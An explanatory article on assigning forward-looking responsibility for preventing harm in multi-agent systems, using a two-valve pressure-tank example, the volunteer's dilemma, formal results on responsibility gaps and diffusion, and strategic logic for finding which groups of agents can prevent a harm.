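# Assigning responsibility for preventing harm in advance in autonomous multi-agent systems

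## What does it mean to make an agent responsible for a harm before it happens?

Making an agent responsible for a harm before it happens means giving that agent the duty to prevent it. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. A multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in the same surroundings, where what happens depends on what all of them do. In such a system, a harm may happen even though two agents could each have stopped it, because each left it to the other or because neither had the duty to act.

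The question has become more practical for software now that some AI systems act as well as answer. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, without asking permission at each step. Their running example is a program that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply herself would defeat the program's purpose, and periodically checking the overall pattern is too coarse to protect what she cares about. They argue that she therefore has to set the program's rules and values beforehand, and decide when it must hand a matter back to her. With a team of such programs, she would also have to decide beforehand which of them acts when a harm threatens.

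### Duties before the event, blame after it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "What is a person responsible for?" can be two questions. It can ask who was at fault when something went wrong, or what falls within a person's charge, as the care of a child falls to its parent. The first question concerns backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable afterwards for something that happened. The second concerns forward-looking responsibility, a duty held before the event to bring about or prevent a state of affairs. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) and *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) make the same distinction, then turn to backward-looking responsibility.

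Being responsible for preventing a harm is connected to being responsible for it afterward. *Towards a Formalization of Responsibility* (de Lima, Royakkers and Dignum, 2008) gives the example of Alice, who works in a company's finance department. On Monday her director makes her responsible for keeping every account positive and lets her decide when and how to move the money. On Tuesday account 1 holds 10,000 euros and account 2 holds 50, and the company will spend 5,000 from account 2 either that day or the next. Alice puts off the transfer until Wednesday, but the company spends the money on Tuesday, and the director tells her that she is responsible for the negative balance. The director first used "responsible" to mean that Alice had an obligation to keep the accounts positive, and then to mean that she was to blame for the overdraft. The director could blame her because she already had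 that obligation. She could also have been certain of meeting it by transferring 5,000 euros on Tuesday, which would have kept both accounts positive whichever day the company spent the money.

However, people can be fully to blame for a harm that none of them prevented. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), imagines a poor swimmer drowning at equal distance from two lifeguards. Either could wade in, but neither does, and the swimmer drowns. Goodin holds each lifeguard fully to blame, rather than dividing the blame between them. The prospect of blame may still move people to act, and Goodin thinks assigning tasks would be pointless if nobody had to account for them later. Blame has less influence on software. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, consider retributive punishment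 meaningless for an artificial agent, though they leave room for sanctions that steer its behaviour. A designer who wants to prevent the harm therefore has to look at the duty itself and at what it takes for a duty to lead to action.

### A tank with two valves

Suppose a pressure tank will burst after two time steps unless an unblocked relief valve is open by then. The tank has two relief valves, left and right, but one is blocked, so opening it has no effect. Agents A and C can each open one valve of their choice, once, in either step. Agent B cannot open either valve, but only B has a sensor that shows which one is blocked, and B can signal this to A and C in the first step. A and C have a full description of the plant except for which valve is blocked.

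Suppose the plant's designer orders A to open the left valve in the second step. If the left valve is the blocked one, A can follow the order exactly and the tank will still burst. The designer could instead order A to see to it that the tank does not burst. Both orders fit Goodin's form "A ought to see to it that X". He calls this a duty if X is one of A's own actions, and a task responsibility if X is a state of affairs that A may choose how to reach. A task responsibility is forward-looking responsibility for a stated task. De Lima and colleagues use "duty" for outcomes as well as actions. Their wider use is more convenient here, so an obligation to ensure is a duty whose content is an outcome.

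An agent can be left with only one way to prevent the harm. Once B has signalled that the left valve is blocked, and C has wasted its only opening on it, A has to open the right valve, because nothing else will save the tank. Goodin argues that such a specific duty lasts only as long as the circumstances that create it. If a repair crew installed a third valve, A would no longer have to open the right one, but it would still be responsible for the tank.

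Task responsibility also requires work that a plain order does not. On Goodin's account, the holder must satisfy itself that some process is under way that will bring about X, check from time to time that the process is still running, and change or replace it if it no longer looks likely to succeed. A may therefore leave C to open the valve, but A must keep checking. If A checks nothing and C opens the clear valve by a lucky guess, the tank survives, but A has still neglected its responsibility. This matters in practice to a designer, because an agent that never checks will also do nothing when C guesses wrong.

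### Being able, being obliged and acting

A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. For example, one strategy for A is "Wait in the first step; in the second, open the valve that B's signal shows to be clear; if there was no signal, open the left one." A plan, as Parker and colleagues use the term, is instead a fixed sequence of actions. A strategy for a group consists of one strategy for each member. An agent or group is able to ensure an outcome if it has a strategy that brings the outcome about whatever all other agents do. An agent that succeeds only when the others cooperate, or when it guesses well, cannot ensure the outcome in this sense.

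A alone cannot ensure that the tank survives, even though one of the two valves works and A can open either. To ensure an outcome, an agent needs a uniform strategy that achieves it, meaning one that prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. A program "knows" something if it is true in every situation compatible with the program's information. Without the signal from B's sensor, A does not know which valve is clear, so it must act the same way in both cases, and either choice fails in one of them. C alone cannot ensure the outcome either, nor can B, which cannot operate the valves.

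A and B can ensure the outcome together if B signals in the first step and A opens the clear valve in the second. B and C can do the same. A and C can ensure it without B by opening one valve each. Each pair is a minimal able group, meaning a group that can ensure an outcome when no smaller part of it can. Strategic logic, the formal theory of such abilities, provides a way to calculate these groups from a model of the system.

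In the planning example that Parker and colleagues use, a self-driving vehicle approaches a junction without information on whether a second vehicle has already crossed it. The two collide only if both move into the junction at the same time, so either can prevent the collision by staying where it is. In the tank example, staying put lets the harm happen, which makes it the harder and more useful test for an assignment of duties.

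*Formal Methods for Responsibility Reasoning in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2021) describes the forward-looking question as who can or should ensure some property. The difference between "can" and "should" matters a good deal, because the agent best able to prevent a harm may not be the one with the duty to prevent it. Goodin gives the case of a mother who neglects her child until it dies. The neighbours could see at close quarters what was going on, but visiting families to check on infants was the job of a public health visitor, who failed to call. The neighbours had the better chance to prevent the death, yet Goodin holds the visitor more responsible because the task was hers.

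Acting is different from having the ability or the duty to act. De Lima and colleagues' formal language has one expression for a group's power to bring something about and another for what will be true if the group follows a given strategy, and they define obligation using both. The tank example shows why these need to be kept separate. A and C can save the tank together even if nobody has asked them to. A and B may have both the ability and the duty to save it, yet A may leave its valve shut. A may also open a valve at random, with no duty and no signal, and happen to pick the clear one.

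### Five conditions for an assignment to lead to action

One can turn these distinctions into a checklist for judging any assignment of duties. The checklist is a working tool, not a theory from the literature.

- Coverage: every hazard has a holder, that is, an agent or group with the duty to prevent it.
- Ability: the holder can prevent it.
- Knowledge: the holder knows of the hazard and of its own duty.
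- Compliance: a holder that can do its duty, and knows of it, does it.
- Takeover: another agent steps in if the holder does not prevent the harm.

Suppose the designer gives the duty to A and B as a pair. B is to signal, and A is to open the clear valve in the second step. C is a backup, also ordered to open the clear valve in the second step. Opening the valve twice does no damage. All five conditions hold here, and each can fail while the other four still hold.

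Coverage fails if the designer thinks of only one of the two cases. For example, the instructions might require B to signal, and A and C to open the right valve, if the left one is blocked. If the right valve is blocked instead, no agent has a duty, and the tank bursts even though all three have followed their instructions. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defines the problem of many hands as a gap in the distribution of responsibility and uses climate change as its example. Three agents and one badly written rule are enough to produce such a gap, although it is usually associated with large numbers of contributors.

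If the designer gives the duty to B alone because B has the best information, B lacks the ability to fulfil it. Goodin suggests that task responsibilities go largely to those with the capacity for them, and he mentions both people well placed to act and people well placed to know when action is necessary. At the tank, these are different agents. B, which has the duty on record, detects the blockage and sends its signal but can do no more. The tank survives only because C, in reserve, receives the signal and opens the valve.

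In the pair A and B, a failure of knowledge occurs if A works from an outdated roster that lists the valves as C's job. A receives B's signal, so it has the information it needs to open the right valve and in that sense is able to do so, but it doesn't know that the task is its own. In Goodin's human example, a security guard who missed a bomb has a fair excuse if he had good reason to think a colleague was supposed to search that corridor. The excuse affects whether he is to blame, but it doesn't protect the people in the building. At the tank, preventing the harm again depends entirely on C.

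An agent may also have the means, the information and the duty to act, and still not act. A fault may stop it, another instruction may take precedence in its program, or it may wait for C to open the valve. This is a failure of compliance, and here too C's order saves the tank. Baum and colleagues list compliance as one of four places where the link between a human principal and an AI agent can break, along with specification, translation and inspection.

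A flaw in the takeover plan can go unnoticed, because the tank is safe as long as A and B do their work. Suppose the designer changes C's order slightly, to "open the clear valve if A has not done so". This looks more economical but would not protect the tank. A has to wait for B's signal, so it opens its valve in the second step. C could find out that A had failed only after that step, when the tank would already have burst. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe the same weakness in a system of three software agents in which only one is responsible for updating a value. If that agent fails, no other can correct the problem, so they recommend that at least two coordinated agents carry some of the responsibility.

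In the tank example, under the better order, C acts in the second step without waiting to learn what A does. If the designer adds a rule that A opens the left valve and C the right one whenever no signal arrives, the plan still works if any one of the three agents does nothing. But it fails if B reports the wrong valve, because A and C then both open the blocked one, as ordered. The designer could guard against that by having A and C ignore B and always open one valve each, but then it may be fatal if either does nothing.

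The five conditions are not equally important. Without coverage, no agent has a duty to which the other conditions could apply. A failure of ability, knowledge or compliance bursts the tank only if takeover also fails, so strengthening takeover helps protect against all three. But takeover depends on the same conditions, because stepping in is itself a task that some agent must hold. Goodin's example is the godparent, who has a secondary responsibility to raise the child if the parents fail. C can likewise serve as a backup only if it has the duty, can fulfil it, knows of it and complies. The designer can put a fourth agent behind C, but that agent must meet the same requirements, and the last agent in the line has no backup.

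## Why name one agent instead of charging all of them?

A designer who worries that a single agent may fail could give the same duty to every agent able to prevent the harm. Once B has signalled which valve is clear, A and C can each save the tank alone, so the designer might tell them both to make sure that one of them does. But each then has a reason to leave the work to the other. The designer can use game theory to calculate how much this matters.

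### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which N agents decide simultaneously whether to act. If at least one acts, every agent gains b. Each agent that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. A driver who phones the authorities wastes the effort if someone else has already phoned, but if every driver assumes that someone else will phone, nobody reports the hazard.

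An agent does best to act if all the others stay idle, and to stay idle if any of them acts. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has N equilibria in which exactly one agent acts, but identical agents that cannot communicate have no way to tell which of them should act. The usual prediction is therefore that each agent stays idle with the same probability, q.

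An agent will choose at random only if acting and idling yield the same on average. Acting yields b − c for certain. Idling yields b unless all N − 1 other agents idle too, so on average it yields b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N agents idle is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

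| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A lone agent would always act. Each additional agent makes the harm more likely, and the chance that nobody acts climbs towards 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit. The agents gain nothing by sometimes staying idle. Acting and idling have the same expected payoff, so each agent averages b − c, which it would also get by always acting. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same reasoning to people evacuating a room, any of whom could stop to rescue an injured person.

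Experiments with people support only half of this. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) ran the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, larger groups also ended up with no volunteer less often. The experimenters were able to explain this by adding random noise to people's choices, since a large group needs only one person to volunteer on a whim. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the typical pattern in the experimental research. The case for naming an agent should therefore rest on the better-supported claim that each member of a large group does less and whether anyone acts is left to chance, rather than on the claim that large groups are more likely to do nothing.

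### What naming an agent changes

Suppose the designer tells five agents that A will act. If the others stay idle, A gets b − c by acting and nothing by idling, so A acts. Given that A acts, each of the others gets b by idling and only b − c by acting too. No agent gains by departing from the announcement, so it holds without sanctions. The announcement leaves the costs and benefits unchanged and selects one of the game's existing equilibria. No agent does worse than if they all acted at random, since A still gets b − c and the other four now get b. Diekmann found that only a version of the game with free communication gives a definitive answer to what a rational player should do. Naming an agent beforehand provides the little communication the players need.

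This stops working if the cost to A exceeds the benefit to A, because A then stays idle even when it knows that nobody else will act. The designer has to name another agent or set a penalty for idleness larger than the difference. In a human organisation, the penalty might be dismissal. With software, the designer may instead be able to change what the program treats as a cost.

Naming also fails if A is disabled and the others don't know it. They expect A to act, so they stay idle and the harm is certain. If A is out of order 5% of the time, the harm happens 5% of the time, which is still better than the 13% for five agents who each decide at random whether to act. If A is out of order 20% of the time, naming nobody would be better. The 13% stays the same even if each of the five agents is out of order 20% of the time, because in equilibrium the working ones act more often to compensate.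 An unreliable agent is therefore a bad choice as the only agent named, however well placed it is.

The effect of naming A also depends on what each agent knows about it. If the others learn that A was named but A doesn't, all five may stay idle. If only A learns of it, an A that simply obeys will act, and the only loss is that another agent may duplicate the work. But an A that weighs the burden of acting against the harm, and knows the others are still acting at random, has no more reason to act than before, because acting and idling are still equally good for it. The announcement gives such an A a reason to act only if A expects the others to rely on the announcement. A roster that each agent reads privately is therefore weaker than one that every agent knows all the others have read.

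### Harms that several agents, or none, could have prevented

"Diffusion of responsibility" has a behavioural meaning and a formal one. The behavioural meaning is that agents tend to act less in a group than alone, which psychologists have offered as one explanation of why bystanders fail to help. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) offers another, using a model in which nobody divides up any obligation, and compares the model with 42 experimental and observational studies. A witness in the model weighs the pride of a welcome intervention against the embarrassment of an unwelcome one. If each person looking on disapproves with probability r, the chance that at least one of N disapproves is 1 − (1 − r)^N. With r at 12% and embarrassment counting twice as much as pride, a witness steps in when there are three witnesses but not when there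 are four.

Ng and Clifton also note that the bystander effect weakens or reverses when the danger is clear and the witnesses are competent to help. That should make designers wary of applying the human findings to machines. A program with nothing like embarrassment wouldn't hold back for that reason, though it may have others. For people, being named might help in a way that the volunteer's dilemma leaves out, because it settles whether stepping in is appropriate.

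Formally, diffusion of responsibility depends on what agents could have done, regardless of their motives. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for a harm if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm regardless of what later agents did. This responsibility is backward-looking, but it requires the ability to ensure an outcome, as does a duty to prevent the harm. Diffusion exists if a harm can occur for which two or more agents are responsible, and a responsibility gap exists if a harm can occur for which no agent is individually responsible.

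In one example, two factories share a river, and the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and responsibility is diffused. The same is true of Goodin's two lifeguards, either of whom could have saved the swimmer.

Responsibility gaps appear in an example with three dancers. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition whose rules require a woman and a man from each team to appear at the opening in the same colour. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours and lose their place. Because they chose independently, none of them could have guaranteed a match.

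Making the dancers choose in turn, with each seeing the earlier choices, closes the gap:

- If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are able to match her. If neither does, both are responsible, so the order has brought in diffusion.
- If Bob chooses first, then Ann, then Charles, the same happens with Ann and Charles.
- If Bob and Charles choose before Ann, only Ann can guarantee a match, by copying either of them. She alone is responsible if the team fails.

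Having Ann choose last leaves a single person to hold to account, but it also leaves nobody to save the team if she gets it wrong. If she chooses first and Bob forgets to match her, Charles can still save the team, so someone who wants the team to dance has reason to hesitate before putting Ann last.

Having agents decide in turn doesn't always close a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both the state clemency board and the governor support it. If the two decide independently, neither can guarantee that an innocent prisoner lives, because the other may refuse. In practice the board decides first, and if it refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, since the governor might have refused later. Neither is then responsible for the execution in this sense, and reversing the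 order would only swap their roles. Requiring the governor to save innocent prisoners would fail the second of the five conditions, ability. The state would have to give one of the two the power to grant clemency alone, or place the duty on them jointly.

Making agents take turns cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists. If two agents could each guarantee that the harm is prevented when choosing independently, each can still guarantee it by taking the same action when they take turns.

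### Elected dictatorships

The obvious way to get exactly one responsible agent is to let one agent decide everything. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, asked how far a group can depart from this without creating a responsibility gap. They describe a decision process as a tree in which one or more agents choose at each branching point and each path ends in a Yes or No. An agent is a "dictator" at a point if, from there on, it can guarantee a Yes and can also guarantee a No. The process is an "elected dictatorship" if every path passes a point where some agent is a dictator, though not necessarily the same agent on each path.

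Their main theorem is that when every agent knows all earlier choices, a process has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gaps because, whatever the outcome, the dictator on that path could have guaranteed the opposite and is therefore responsible. In their example, a university dean may decide a question alone or send it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have settled the matter either way, and so is responsible even for what the committee decides.

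A simplified US Senate, with two senators and a vice president who votes only to break a tie, has gaps. The vice president is a dictator when the senators disagree. When they agree, nobody is, because either senator's vote could have been cancelled by the other's, leaving the decision to the vice president.

The theorem covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, which is more than a designer needs to prevent harm. To launch American Minuteman missiles, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. Each of the three can stop a launch, so each is responsible if one happens. None of them can guarantee a launch, so nobody is responsible if it fails to happen, and Naumov and Tao count this as a gap. If the launch is the harm to prevent, the gap is harmless, and closing it by giving one person the power to guarantee a launch would be dangerous. In the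 factory example, there is likewise no gap if the fish die, although neither factory is a dictator. In the tank example, once B has signalled, A and C can each guarantee that the tank survives, but neither can guarantee that it bursts.

The theorem is more complicated when agents have incomplete information. Naumov and Tao count an agent as responsible only if it knows its strategy for preventing the harm, and A at the tank doesn't know its strategy before the signal. They show that, under this definition, the class of gap-free processes lies strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

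A companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), proves that when agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, any decision process without diffusion of responsibility is an elected dictatorship. Roughly, if one agent can settle the matter early and another can settle it differently later, there will be some result that both could have avoided. To prevent this, the process must keep every result open until one agent makes the final choice.

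With only two agents, a process without diffusion must be a dictatorship, in which one agent can guarantee any result from the start. The proof treats the process as a race to become the dictator. In a two-player race where each player sees all the moves, one player always has a winning strategy, so that player is effectively the dictator from the start. With three agents, the dictator need not be fixed at the start. In the paper's example, a colonial assembly can send a bill to either the governor or the king. The king's decision is final, while the governor may return the bill to the assembly for a final vote or pass it to the king. Exactly one of the three is a dictator by the last step, though none is at the outset. A team of software agents that routes each hazard to one agent, and gives that agent the final say, would have much the same structure.

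"Electing" a single decision-maker does not by itself prevent diffusion of responsibility. Under the US Constitution, Congress can block a bill, or pass it and override a presidential veto. By the paper's formal definition, that makes Congress a dictator and the arrangement an elected dictatorship, although the paper's introduction lists this arrangement among those that are not. Yet if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law, so responsibility is diffused between them.

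### Why a single responsible agent may still let the harm happen

Jiang and Naumov show that automatically checking an assignment for gaps and diffusion is hard even in a very restricted case, where each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which combinations of actions avoid the harm. Checking for gaps means asking whether, for every combination of actions that ends in harm, there is an agent with an alternative action that would have prevented the harm for every choice by the later agents. That question alternates "for every", "there is" and "for every", which places it in the complexity class Π3. Checking for diffusion requires one fewer alternation, which places it in Π2.

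Both problems are "complete" for their class, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in it. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for such problems and widely believe that none exists. Small teams are manageable because a computer can check every combination of the agents' options. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 combinations, while forty have about a trillion.

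Jiang and Naumov find that checking for gaps and diffusion together is only Π2-complete, which makes it easier than checking for gaps alone. The reason is that when every harm has exactly one responsible agent, later agents cannot affect the outcome once the first agent able to guarantee prevention has acted. If a later agent could still change the outcome, both agents would be responsible for some harm. In this setting, a designer who requires exactly one responsible agent for every harm therefore also rules out takeover, so no other agent can correct the responsible agent's mistake.

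Jiang and Naumov open with a real accident. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry behind him, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and broke his neck. In their model, the uncle could have guaranteed that there was no collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have guaranteed it. Exactly one agent is therefore responsible, with no responsibility gap and no diffusion, but this neither prevented the collision nor made it less harmful. The formal results establish who could have prevented a harm, but they don't show that this agent had a duty to prevent it, saw it coming or would act.

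### Several holders, and guards who rely on each other

People differ in ways that the simple volunteer's dilemma ignores, and this is a strong reason to make more than one agent responsible. Bergstrom and colleagues put people in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group a 10-dollar bonus. Anyone with a bonus could offer to give up a small sum so that the member without one would receive most of a bonus too, and the experimenters took the money only from the first to volunteer. When only one member could help, between 17% and 21% refused to give up 1 dollar, and 40% to 42% refused to give up 4 dollars. Being the only possible helper is about as close as this experiment comes to being named as the responsible person. Naming someone who would rather leave the job undone achieves nothing without some further pressure.

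Larger groups were more likely to produce a helper, even though each member was less willing to help. In the anonymous version with a $4 cost, 55% of people refused when seven could help, compared with 40% when only one could. If the seven decided independently, the chance that all of them refused was about 1.5%. Bergstrom and colleagues attribute the success of large groups to people who want to be the one who helps, an estimated 15% to 36% of their subjects. The comparison is somewhat biased toward large groups, because volunteering costs less on average when only one volunteer has to pay. Still, a designer should have chosen seven unnamed people over one randomly named person here.

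After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards may produce less security. One reason is social shirking, where each guard does less because they rely on the others to notice and respond. He also pointed to common-mode errors, where one cause defeats several guards at once, and to overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they feel better protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error.

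Shirking alone cancels out the benefit of having more people only if it is severe. In the 4-dollar experiment, the refusal rate among seven people would have had to rise from 55% to about 88% before the group did worse than a single person. That calculation assumes independent decisions. Guards who watch each other or share a faulty alarm don't decide independently, so a designer can't tell how much protection they give from their number alone.

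Whether several holders face the volunteer's dilemma depends on what the designer orders them to do. If the order is "Make sure that one of you opens the clear valve", A and C face the dilemma, because either can meet the order by relying on the other. They avoid it if the order is "A, open the clear valve; C, open it too", because each then has its own duty, which the other's action can't discharge. This second order is the plan that protects the tank, and it involves diffusion by the formal definition, since A and C could each prevent the burst.

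When both agents are responsible, both do the work every time. This is acceptable at the tank because opening the valve twice does no damage. But two nursing robots might each give a patient the same dose of a drug, so the designer has to name one robot to give it and let the other act only on a reliable sign that the first has not.

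## How does strategic logic find the agents able to prevent a harm?

Strategic logic describes a system as a game and identifies which groups of agents have a strategy that prevents the harm whatever the other agents do. The tank is small enough to work through by hand. For larger systems, designers use a model checker, a program that checks whether a given formula is true of a described system.

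### The tank as a game

The usual description is a concurrent game structure. It consists of:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states, each a complete snapshot of the system at one moment;
- for every agent and state, the actions that the agent can take there;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every state and joint action. A joint action is one action from each agent, all chosen at the same time.

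Each joint action leads to exactly one next state, so the modeller has to treat chance as an agent too, called Nature. In the tank's start state, only Nature has a choice: to block the left valve or the right one. In the first step, A and C can each wait, open the left valve or open the right one. B can signal that the left valve is blocked, signal that the right one is, or stay silent. That gives 27 joint actions in each of two states, which lead to 54 states after the first step. Each state specifies which valve is blocked, who has opened what, and what B signalled. After the second step, the tank has either burst or survived.

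Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas about such games, including ⟨⟨G⟩⟩□¬burst. Here ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ means that group G has a strategy to ensure what follows, □ means "now and at every later moment", and ¬ means "not". The formula is true in a state if G has a strategy under which the tank never bursts, however the agents outside G act.

If every agent can see the whole state, a model checker can work backwards. It lists all states in which the tank has not burst, then removes every state in which G cannot ensure that the next state is also on the list. It repeats the removal until the list stops shrinking. G can prevent the burst from any state left on the list.

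When G is A alone, the states that drop off the list are those in which A has already used its opening on the blocked valve and C has not opened the clear one. The start state stays, because A can see which valve is clear and open it. So {A} is able to save the tank, and so is {C}. B is in neither group because its sensor shows only what everyone can already see.

### Acting on what an agent can tell apart

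In the actual tank, only B can see which valve is blocked. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, model such cases by specifying which states each agent cannot tell apart. They allow only uniform strategies, in which an agent chooses the same action in all the states it cannot tell apart. The agent must also have the same actions available in those states, because otherwise it could use the available actions to distinguish them.

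Their strategies are memoryless, meaning that an agent chooses by looking only at the current state. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) points out that an agent can still use its past observations if the model records them in the states. At the tank, A can act in the second step on a signal from the first because the later states include that signal. If the modeller left the signal out, the calculation would wrongly show that A and B cannot save the tank together.

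With uniform strategies, working backwards one state at a time can give the wrong answer. If Nature has blocked the left valve, the strategy "open the right valve" saves the tank. If Nature has blocked the right valve, "open the left valve" saves it. Both strategies are uniform, so A has a winning strategy in each of the two states that can follow the start, and working backwards would give the result that A can also win from the start. But A cannot tell the two states apart, so it needs one strategy that works in both, and it has none.

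The result also depends on which state the calculation begins from. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes objective ability, which requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, from subjective ability, which requires one that succeeds from every state the group's members consider possible. Once Nature has blocked the left valve, A has the objective ability to save the tank, but could do so only by a lucky guess.

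Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the objective version. A designer who applied their definition after Nature's move would find that A needs no help. Applying it before Nature's move fixes this, because the strategy then has to work whichever valve Nature blocks. *Fixpoint Approximation* connects the two kinds of ability with a similar device, an added first state from which a dummy agent outside the group can move to any state the group considers possible.

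### Which groups are able

Yazdanpanah and colleagues call a group "forward responsible" for a harm in a given state if the group has a uniform strategy from that state that keeps the system out of all harmful states, and no smaller part of the group has one. A group can be forward responsible in this sense without having a duty to prevent the harm.

In the tank example, the definition picks out the same three pairs as before: {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. A doesn't qualify alone even though B can signal, because A's strategy would also have to work if B stayed silent or sent a false signal. Groups that include Nature don't count, since nobody can give Nature a duty.

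Ignorance can greatly enlarge the minimal group able to prevent a harm. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, exactly one of whom has a live bullet. If they knew who had it, that marksman alone could save the prisoner by not firing. Since none of them knows, they can guarantee that the prisoner lives only if all ten hold their fire.

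A minimal able group can be larger than the smallest able group. Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine four leaders who visit a king and can each drop a pill into his wine. North's pill contains 1 gram of poison and East's contains 3, while West's contains 3 grams of antidote and South's contains 5. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 or more grams of either left over will kill the king. North and South can keep him alive by holding back their pills. North, East and West can also do it without South if only East drops its pill. That leaves 3 grams of poison if South does nothing and 2 grams of antidote if South adds its pill. No two of these three could guarantee the king's survival, so the three are a minimal able group even though they outnumber North and South.

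Earlier definitions treated cases with several able groups differently. Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, call a group "responsible" only if it can prevent the harm and every other able group contains it. They call any minimal able group "weakly responsible". In their example, two cars will crash if both drivers set off. Either driver can prevent this by waiting, and a relative of the second driver can do so by poisoning him so that he cannot drive. Each of the three is weakly responsible, and no group is responsible in the stricter sense. The tank example likewise has three weakly responsible pairs and no responsible group.

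Bulling and Dastani also define the "most responsible" agents as those who belong to every minimal able group. In one of their examples, the minimal able groups are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4}, so agent 2 is the most responsible. A designer should treat such an agent as a weak point, because no group can guarantee prevention without it. The tank has no such agent, because any two of the three agents can save it.

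This definition covers only single steps, so it cannot represent a plan in which B signals and then A opens a valve. Yazdanpanah and Dastani (2016), in *Distant group responsibility in multi-agent systems*, removed that limit by asking whether a group can preclude an outcome within a given number of steps. A and C can make the tank safe in one step, while A and B need two. But the 2016 definition assumes full information, and with full information A could save the tank alone.

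### Pooled and individual knowledge

In the calculation above, B's knowledge helps A only if B signals it to A, which is one of B's actions in the game. Baier and colleagues instead assume that the members of a group share what they know. They model a system as a game tree, in which one agent moves at each branching point. States that an agent cannot tell apart when it moves form an "information set", and the agent must make the same choice in every state in the set.

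Baier and colleagues test a group by treating it as a single player. This player can tell two states apart if the member whose turn it is can do so, or if the members' combined record of earlier observations and actions differs between the two states. A and B therefore count as able even if B cannot signal, because B sees which valve is blocked and the combined player knows this when A's turn comes. The record contains only what a member observes when it has a move, so for the result to hold, a modeller who removes B's signal must give B some other move before A's, even one with no effect.

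*Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) builds the same assumption into ATL. Its example is a shell game in which one guesser sees where the ball goes but cannot pick a shell, and the other can pick a shell but hasn't seen the ball. Neither guesser can be sure of winning alone, but they can if they share their knowledge. In this version of ATL, a member's strategy must choose the same action only in situations that the group cannot tell apart using its combined knowledge.

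The minimal able groups at the tank depend on these assumptions:

| Who can see which valve is blocked | Can B signal? | What a member can act on | Minimal able groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Makes no difference | Its own knowledge | {A}, {C} |
| Only B | Yes | Its own knowledge | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Only B | No | Its own knowledge | {A, C} |
| Only B | No | The group's pooled knowledge | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

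The last two rows describe the same plant but give different answers. If the designer relied on the last row and gave the duty to A and B, A would have to guess, and the tank would burst whenever it guessed wrong. It is reasonable to assume that agents pool their knowledge if they read a common record before every action, but not if messages can arrive late or get lost. It is safer to assume that each agent acts only on its own knowledge and to include every message as an action, because the calculation then covers how agents share what they know.

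### How an extra member can remove an ability

A group that has the objective ability to prevent a harm keeps it when another agent joins, since the newcomer can choose to do nothing. Jiang and colleagues prove that the same holds for groups that pool their knowledge. A group can lose its subjective ability, however, if its strategy has to succeed from every state that some member considers possible, because a newcomer who knows less than the others adds to those states.

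Suppose B has signalled that the left valve is blocked and A has received the signal, so A can save the tank alone. Another agent, D, is a logging program that cannot touch the valves and doesn't know whether the signal reached A. As far as D knows, A may have heard nothing and either valve may be blocked. In those cases A would have to guess, so no strategy for A and D succeeds in all of them. By this definition, {A, D} is unable to save the tank, even though {A} is able to and D cannot interfere.

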